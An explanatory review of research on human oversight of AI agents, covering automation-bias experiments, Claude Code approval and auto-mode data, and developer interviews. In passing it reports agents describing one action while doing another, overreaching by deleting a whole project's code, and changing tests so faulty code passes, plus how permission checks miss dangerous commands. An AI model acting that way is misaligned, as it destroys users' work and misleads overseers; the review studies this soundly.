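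This study comes closer to testing misread intent than the others, but its participants checked a plan against somebody else's written brief, so they had no unstated wish for the AI to get wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't set out to compare the three kinds of fault, so their results can't show whether a step based on a misreading of the task is harder to notice than an irrelevant one. They collected the data in mid-2025, and later models may make different and less visible mistakes.

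### Checking an agent's account of its work

Reviewers also often rely on the agent's descriptions during and after a task. In preparatory work for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was describing one action and performing another. A person who reads only the description can't catch such an error. Participants typically looked at the final screenshot first and went through the history only if the result seemed wrong.

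In five trials, two with hotel bookings and three with the cooking game Overcooked, participants failed to identify an error. They explained that the agent had kept working after its mistake, so they expected it to correct itself later. A principal might likewise excuse a doubtful step in a plan, assuming that a later step will deal with it.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed finished runs, shown either as a chat or as a workflow. Some errors came from the agent and some from the request. In one run, the agent treated a fictional place on a CV as a real European location, an error a reviewer could discover by looking the place up. In another, the prompt left out the requirement to put non-fiction books on a third sheet, an omission that only someone who knew what the user wanted could notice.

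None of these experiments had people review a current model's plan that misread their own request, and no other published study appears to have done so. Yang's cancellation letter came close in its treatment of intent, but the assistant was scripted and the text was a letter instead of a plan. A direct test would have participants write a request for something they need and privately record what they mean on a point the wording leaves open. The agent would then follow either the intended reading or the other one, chosen at random, and the researchers would compare how often people object in each case and ask them why.

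## Experiments on automation bias and the reviewer's expertise

Most of the people who judged AI plans in those experiments had no professional knowledge of the task. Researchers have also tested pilots and doctors, who know their work far better, with machine advice that was sometimes wrong. Experience helped the doctors in one of these experiments, but even the most experienced often followed the machine's advice. It is less clear what this implies for someone checking how an agent interpreted their own request.

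### Bad advice and missing warnings

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students took part, half of them with the computer. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were completely reliable, and told those with the computer that it was highly reliable but could be wrong.

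When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, the students made an error of commission about 65% of the time, meaning they did the wrong thing because the computer recommended it. Students with the computer also made errors of omission, failing to respond to problems it didn't flag. They missed about 41% of the events in which the gauges showed a problem and the computer gave no alert, while students who had only the gauges missed 3% of the same events.

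The omission result is stronger evidence because both groups faced the same events. The 65% figure has no comparison, since students without the computer had no bad advice to follow.

Approving a plan can be an error of commission or omission. A principal who meant local branches but approves a plan to "delete the remote branches" makes an error of commission. The branch plan doesn't specify local or remote, so approving it is closer to an error of omission. The principal assumes there is nothing to ask because the plan contains no question.

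Professional pilots also made errors of commission. During simulated flights, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

Part of the explanation may be that some pilots thought they had checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A principal who is later asked about the branch plan might similarly remember reading the word "local".

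### Where the reviewer's attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey give the best-known explanation of automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. They link it to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both depend on how people divide their attention.

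Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The machine usually works, so looking away from it rarely does harm, and each uneventful stretch encourages the operator to look less often. Automation bias can arise in a similar way. Some people follow a recommendation without looking at the other evidence, and others look at that evidence without taking it in.

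Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias.

If they are right, a principal who reads one plan with nothing else to do should catch more errors than someone supervising three agents and answering email. Expertise would help only when the expert pays attention. A programmer who knows exactly what `git push origin --delete` does gains nothing from that knowledge if they approve the command while thinking about something else.

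But inattention can't easily explain every case. A wrong suggestion can still change which category radiologists choose for an image they have examined.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). For each one, they chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

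| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience helped only when it was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time.

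The differences probably overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt compared with having no AI. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real product.

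These suggestions were bare categories with no persuasive prose, so automation bias doesn't require fluency. According to the same review, the fluent, assured language of generative models could plausibly make the bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later randomised trial in Pakistan that used a language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o but didn't have to, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

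Half the doctors received the six recommendations unmodified. For the others, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Independent doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were marking. The doctors being tested averaged 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

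The lower scores include three cases where the advice was sound, so the drop in the other three was probably about twice as large. Again, there was no group without AI advice. There was also no group without the course, so the trial shows that doctors can still be misled by faulty AI advice after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped.

Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did have a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline. The paper also cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently.

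Less experienced doctors may also gain more from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases. Their performance differed significantly by experience at first, but not after they saw a model's list of possible diagnoses. Each level had only seven doctors, so the study could have missed smaller differences. Still, the people with the most reason to use an AI may be the least able to catch its errors.

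### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a defined task, such as giving a calculator a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Three experiments tested the idea with puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. Most participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question, and hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not.

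Participants who consulted the assistant adopted its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. If overriding the assistant counts as rejecting a plan, they had a detection rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 7%. People with access to the assistant were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

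The 80% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because many people give the tempting answer without any help. Wrong answers from the assistant lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall, and people opened the chat on 53% of those questions. Assuming the assistant affected accuracy only when people opened the chat, the loss was about 27 points on the questions where they consulted it. So in every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, people adopted it about 80 times, but they would have been wrong anyway in roughly 53 of those cases.

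The third experiment tested whether people would think harder if accuracy mattered to them. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they were right. The table includes people who never opened the chat.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with a right AI answer available | Correct with a wrong AI answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
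| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People given rewards and feedback overrode wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without them, and they overrode right answers less often. But they also did much better on the question they answered without AI. Compared with that question, their accuracy was about 19 points lower when the assistant gave a wrong answer, a larger drop than the 12 points for people without rewards, because more of them could answer correctly on their own.

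Shaw and Nave changed the rewards and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Feedback on misread intent would be hard to provide, because a principal who approves a wrong plan may not find out it was wrong for weeks, if ever.

The word "surrender" also implies more than the experiments measured. Someone who read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluency encourages surrender, but they didn't vary the wording of the AI's replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that they also didn't test whether humanlike cues in the replies cause surrender. People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, but that is a correlation.

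The puzzles also required an answer, whereas a reviewer can admit to being unsure. AI advice may make people less likely to do so. According to the title of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

### Refusing good advice

Studies that plant many errors make deference look worse than it usually is. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time, and in the first two experiments participants got no feedback that would have revealed this. They could reasonably assume that a popular chatbot could solve short puzzles. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

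Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a machine in 90%, and that their errors are independent. In 27% of cases only the machine is right, and in 7% only the doctor is. In general, if the person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, then when exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the machine is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

For this doctor the chance is 79%. A doctor who can't tell when the machine is wrong should therefore follow it every time. An experiment that looked only at the 7% of cases where the machine is wrong would show only automation bias.

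People also reject good advice. In Dratsch's study, radiologists at every level of experience chose a wrong category for about one mammogram in five when the suggestion they saw was right. Work by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Shaw and Nave cite, suggests that people become reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports a trial run in late 2023 that is often cited as evidence of under-reliance, meaning people make too little use of good advice. Some doctors could use a language model alongside their usual resources, while others had only the usual resources. Access to the model didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model working alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers wrote the prompts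 when the model worked alone, and the doctors wrote their own, so some doctors may simply have received worse answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of a model's advice had a large effect. Doctors who saw the model's standard output were about 5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without advice, a difference that could easily be chance. So when people appear to refuse good advice, the cause may partly be how it was presented.

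### Why a request differs from a diagnosis

A radiologist and an AI look at the same image, and a biopsy can often settle which of them was right. But an agent learns about the principal's wishes only from the request and whatever files or messages it can read, and the principal knows things that the agent may have no way of discovering.

The case for deference reverses when the question is what the principal meant. Suppose the principal is right about this 99% of the time and the agent 95% of the time. When exactly one of them is right, the formula gives only a 16% chance that it is the agent. A principal who notices that a restatement differs from what they meant should therefore nearly always trust themselves, even if the agent is excellent at programming.

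Deferring to the agent on the plan's steps and their effects, though, can be as reasonable as the doctor's policy of following the machine. The danger is that the principal also defers on the restatement. Someone who has learned that the agent knows more about Git than they do might see "remote branches", feel a slight doubt, and decide that this must be the proper name for what they wanted.

Dratsch's radiologists also received a specific category that they could compare with their own judgment, whereas the branch plan leaves both readings open. The medical figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often principals would miss a misreading of their intent. They may be a better guide to how often principals would miss faulty steps in work they don't understand.

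### Article 14 and the limits of awareness

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

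These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent that tidies branches would generally fall outside both groups.

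Knowing that an automated aid has limits seems to be weak protection on its own. Skitka's students knew that the computer could be wrong, the airline pilots knew that one alert wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on AI. All three groups still made many errors. But these studies didn't compare them with people who lacked the warning or training, and those people might have done even worse.

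In a later experiment that did vary the instructions, Skitka and colleagues found that training focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent the bias, since training can apparently reduce one form of it. If the result carries over to plans, a principal who knows about automation bias might be more willing to challenge a plan that states the wrong reading, but no more likely to notice that the branch plan leaves the question open.

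In the same experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. For most AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The crews worked together, so their result doesn't show that the rule will fail.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can suggest the wrong cause and so the wrong correction. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the reasons people miss what a machine has missed. A reviewer might trust the agent too much, but might also be short of time or have no other source to check against, and being told about automation bias wouldn't solve either of those problems.

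A sense of responsibility may help more than knowing about the bias. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But trying to make some pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect on performance, so careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable.

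## Approval records and a controlled test from deployed coding agents

Most participants in the experiments so far worked on invented tasks and had little to lose from a wrong approval. Companies that sell coding agents can count what customers approve during real work, and in 2026 Anthropic published several such counts for Claude Code. These counts cover far more decisions than any laboratory study, but nobody knows which approved requests were faulty. Anthropic also commissioned a test with planted faults, which gives a detection rate for dangerous commands rather than for flawed plans.

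### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic reported in its earlier post on auto mode that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The company gives no sample or period for either number, so part of the apparent increase may come from a change in how it counted. Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high means many users click through by reflex, but it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

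Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, 13 times the rate at which they refuse prompts. Anthropic offers this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. Closer scrutiny may well explain part of the difference, since a plan comes before work starts and is written in ordinary language.

But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose people object to each step of a plan as often as they refuse a prompt, 3% of the time, and reject the plan if they object to any step. They would then reject about 39% of 16-step plans, even if they read plans no more closely than prompts.

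Users are also more likely to have an opinion about the steps in a plan than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify who made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out, such as which command to run. Users who leave the choice of commands to the agent have little reason to refuse one.

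Users may also reject a plan because they want a change, such as one more test, even if they like most of it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, separates outright rejections from reports that something is broken and from corrections, where the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information. Anthropic's 39% would be much more informative if the company had divided it the same way.

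None of these figures measures how often reviewers catch plans based on a misread intent. If 5 plans in 100 had that flaw, as in the earlier example, at least 34 of the 39 rejected plans would not have had it. The rejections could include anywhere from none to all five of the misread plans.

The approval rate isn't a good measure of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. If so, a tool that learned from past approvals which actions to allow would treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

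### Permission given in advance

The 97% also excludes actions that never reached a prompt. Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which are standing permissions for commands that match a pattern. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files.

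Sixty-two percent of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

OpenAI has described similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's restricted area and the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. A "sizable minority" of users had allowed all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its restrictions switched off.

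In the same post, Trębacz and colleagues report that an automated reviewer approved 99.1% of actions. This rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 97% because it doesn't measure human approval. They don't report how often people refuse, and no other vendor appears to have published a refusal rate for its users.

A standing permission makes it harder to catch an agent misreading the user's intent, because the user approves actions before the agent has interpreted the request. Someone who allows all Git commands on Monday has already approved deleting remote branches on Thursday, whatever they ask the agent to do that day.

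These rules also make the rise from 93% to 97% harder to interpret. If they remove mostly routine prompts, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, and attentive users should refuse more of them. Users instead refused a smaller share, which suggests habit, but the evidence is weak because the agents also improved and the users who still see prompts may differ from those who have turned them off.

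### One dangerous command in each session

For its controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study and worked in an environment built for it, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

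Only 143 testers refused, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often either the testers or the check caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to calculate how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
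| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused just 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse as sessions get longer, which fits approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned session lengths at random, so the people who reach a fiftieth prompt may be the ones who click fastest.

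Suppose half the testers always catch 29% of dangerous commands and the other half always catch 5%. If the first half read slowly and never reach 50 prompts, the refusal rate would fall from 17% early to 5% late, even though nobody had become less attentive. Fatigue probably played some part. To measure it, an experimenter would have to randomize when each person sees the dangerous command and make sure everyone stays long enough to see it.

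Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. In Turan's model of attention, a reviewer starts out perfect and declines to a floor of 20%. These testers' best rate, about 17%, was below that floor.

The artificial setting may have lowered the detection rate, because testers lose nothing if an agent wipes a disposable environment and may reasonably assume that the study's organisers have made it safe. The setting could also have raised the rate, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The vendor recorded only the decision, so the result doesn't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it but didn't understand it, or who understood it but didn't care.

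It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison calls them paid developers. Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions but pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 13.6%.

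The company also had a stake in the result, which it published in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports on the company's website that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The company's stake is no reason to doubt the count of 143, but it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test with commands they chose themselves, which nobody appears to have done.

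### An independent test with a higher detection rate

The closest outside comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with preregistered main analyses. It tested overreach, in which an agent does more than its task requires. In one group, 34 people decided on actions through permission prompts, and each saw seven overreaching actions. They approved 96 of the 238 (40%), so the detection rate was 60%, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test.

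The difference may come from how often the faults appeared. Someone who has already caught two overreaching actions has good reason to read the next prompt carefully, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among what may have been dozens of harmless ones. Real work is probably more like Anthropic's test in this respect. The two experiments also used different tasks and different faults, so nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed.

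Another group wrote permission rules beforehand and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached a prompt. This comparison was exploratory, and people with strict rules would have seen fewer prompts, so more permissive participants may account for part of the higher figure. Even counting the actions its rules blocked, this group stopped about 25 percentage points less overreach than the group with prompts alone in the initial sample of 94 people. The uncertainty is large (roughly 10 to 40 points), but the result gives little support for using standing permissions as a substitute for attention.

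Recognising overreach requires comparing the action with the task, so overreach is closer to misread intent than an obviously dangerous command is. None of Anthropic's testers had to notice a misunderstanding, so the 13.6% doesn't measure how often principals would catch one. The automated check isn't clearly a good substitute for the principal here, because most of the misses Anthropic examined earlier were about whether the user's consent covered the action.

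### Harm in flagged sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded, from 0 to 10, how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

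Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity. These figures are better evidence than the approval rate because they measure what happened to real projects and account for what the user had asked for.

However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode could have a million sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

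Users also chose their own mode. Those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier, which would make manual review look worse than it is. A model assigned the grades, which count unrequested harm from any cause. Neither figure would include an agent that misread a request and spent an afternoon building the wrong feature.

On 22 October, two months after auto mode became the default in Claude Code, the company announced that it would extend the default the following week to new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It said Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their accounts. The safety figures in the post cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker support for the wider change, which will affect people doing other kinds of work.

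Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems, and some of its customers do. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer who runs all his coding in auto mode returns to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. These engineers read a small number of actions they have chosen as important. The 13.6% comes from testers who clicked through every prompt in someone else's project, so it is a poor guide to how well selective review works.

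### Public reports of damaged files

Anthropic has data only on its own customers, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of 13 coding agents misusing access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Confirmed harm appeared in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

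They judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide, and at least six reports had both problems. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

So in most of the 105 cases, the agent made no request that a user could have misjudged. Better wording would have helped those users only if it had persuaded them to leave the prompts on. Zhong and colleagues attribute the habit of allowing everything to prompts that are too frequent and too uninformative. That is plausible, but they relied on written reports and did not run an experiment that varied the prompts.

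The study also gives some idea of how often agents misread requests. Zhong and colleagues classified 76 reports as cases where the agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to archive or rename them. In another 50, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

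The 76 is probably too high as a count of misread intent, because it includes agents that changed a test so that faulty code would pass when the user wanted the code fixed. Those agents may have understood the request.

These are shares of published complaints, so they can't provide a detection rate. They leave out users who refused a bad command and had nothing to report, as well as users who never discovered the damage. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they noticed it, but this figure excludes misreadings that were never discovered. Late discovery matters because many losses were permanent. In 40% of cases with a known outcome, the user couldn't fully recover what the agent had destroyed or leaked.

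### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

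The records also fit other explanations. A user in manual mode can object by refusing a prompt, while one in automatic mode has to interrupt, so some of the increase may come from users making the same objections in a different way. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Users who reach 750 sessions also aren't a random sample of those who started.

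People may catch many misreadings when they interrupt the agent. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in the largest group (32%) users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. That group includes both misunderstood requests and facts the agent lacked. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky command. A misunderstanding may be easier to see in half-finished work than in a plan, much as people in the currency experiment were better at judging the result than the plan that produced it.

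Watching works only if the damage builds up slowly or the user can undo it. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and deleting a remote branch takes a moment. A user who looks up from their email and sees the deletion in progress is probably too late to stop it.

The agent can also stop itself. When Claude did so, it was to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's count doesn't show how often the agent failed to ask when it should have, as it did with the branch plan.

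### Work that looks finished

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) bears more directly on polish. "Fluency" in the title means skill in using AI, not ease of reading. A model looked for 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or a small app.

Users who received artifacts were more likely than other users to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points).

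Of these behaviours, pointing out missing context is the closest to noticing that the words "local" and "remote" are missing from the branch plan. The drop fits the idea that people stop looking for gaps once work appears complete. Anthropic suggests this explanation and two others. Factual precision may matter less in tasks such as designing a web page, and users may test an artifact by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, which wouldn't appear in the conversation.

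The extra direction may also mean that users who explain their goal more fully at the start leave less context for Claude to miss, so they have less to point out later. Nobody varied how polished the artifacts looked while keeping their content the same. A company with this much traffic could quite easily test this by showing some users a plain draft and others a finished-looking version of the same document, with the same omission in both.

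## Interviews and surveys of people who supervise agents

Usage records show that people check facts less often once an AI's work looks finished. The records don't show why, but interviewers can ask. In interviews, developers describe checking the plan instead of the work. Some also describe ways of planning that might expose a misreading early, but developers can only report misreadings they noticed.

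### Before, during and after the agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used coding agents at least several times a week. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to talk.

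The researchers found four kinds of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- Co-planning means working out the goal and the approach with the agent before it starts.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in if something goes wrong.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished work.

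These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what developers do before, during and after an agent's run.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it was finished, and they rarely monitored agents during the work. On serious projects they usually gave an agent small jobs that took a minute or less, so there was little to watch. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted their agents more often may have been giving them longer jobs.

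### Checking the plan instead of the work

Reviewing everything an agent produces takes a long time, and the developers had found four shortcuts. The most relevant here is to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did, and so judge the finished work by whether the plan looks good. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that five of the 17 developers did this. One, who doesn't read the agent's reasoning line by line, said, "I just look at the plan". Another said that criticising every step isn't practical when he has to move fast. He has the agent help write a requirements document, a technical specification and an implementation plan, and then a list of tasks that the agent can "blindly follow".

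The shortcut fails if the agent departs from the plan, and also if the agent follows a plan based on a misreading of the request. In the branch example, the agent would follow its plan exactly. A principal who reviewed this work by rereading the plan would see the same ambiguous word again, but would now believe they had already checked it.

Users complain much more about agents that depart from plans than about bad plans. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents failing to do a job as the user expected, and found 6,623 instances. The agent departed from the expected way of working in 763 of them, for example by departing from a plan the user had accepted. The plan itself was at fault in 117, because it left out an objective, changed the goal or was needlessly complicated.

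Departures from the plan may not be six times as common as bad plans. A user can find a departure by comparing the result with the plan, but a plan based on a misreading of the request may look fine to the end. Users who catch a bad plan before the work starts also have less reason to complain about it online.

The interviews are fairly weak evidence of how much developers rely on the shortcut. The developer who just looks at the plan also said all that matters is what the agent did in the end, so he may have checked the result too. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat the effort developers put into planning as further evidence, but one developer explained that effort differently, saying that changing a design is easier than changing code.

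The other three shortcuts were treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skimming for signs of trouble, and trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit".

Tests catch a misreading only if they cover the point that the agent misread, and an agent that writes its own tests will probably build the same misreading into them. One developer suggested that people take full responsibility for the tests and never look at the code. He added that the specification would have to capture everything the product's manager or designer really wants, which leaves the original problem unsolved.

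### Reviewing code that somebody else wrote

Plans appeal to developers partly because code is hard to read. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they struggled to review code they hadn't written. One described her understanding of an agent's code as "very surface level" and had spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Another compared reviewing such code to reading someone else's handwriting. Agents also write a lot of code, and when asked for a correction they may change other parts too, so the developer has to review everything again.

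The effort they made depended on the project. One developer, whose code has to fit into a larger system, reads and approves every line because colleagues rely on him to know exactly how it works. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

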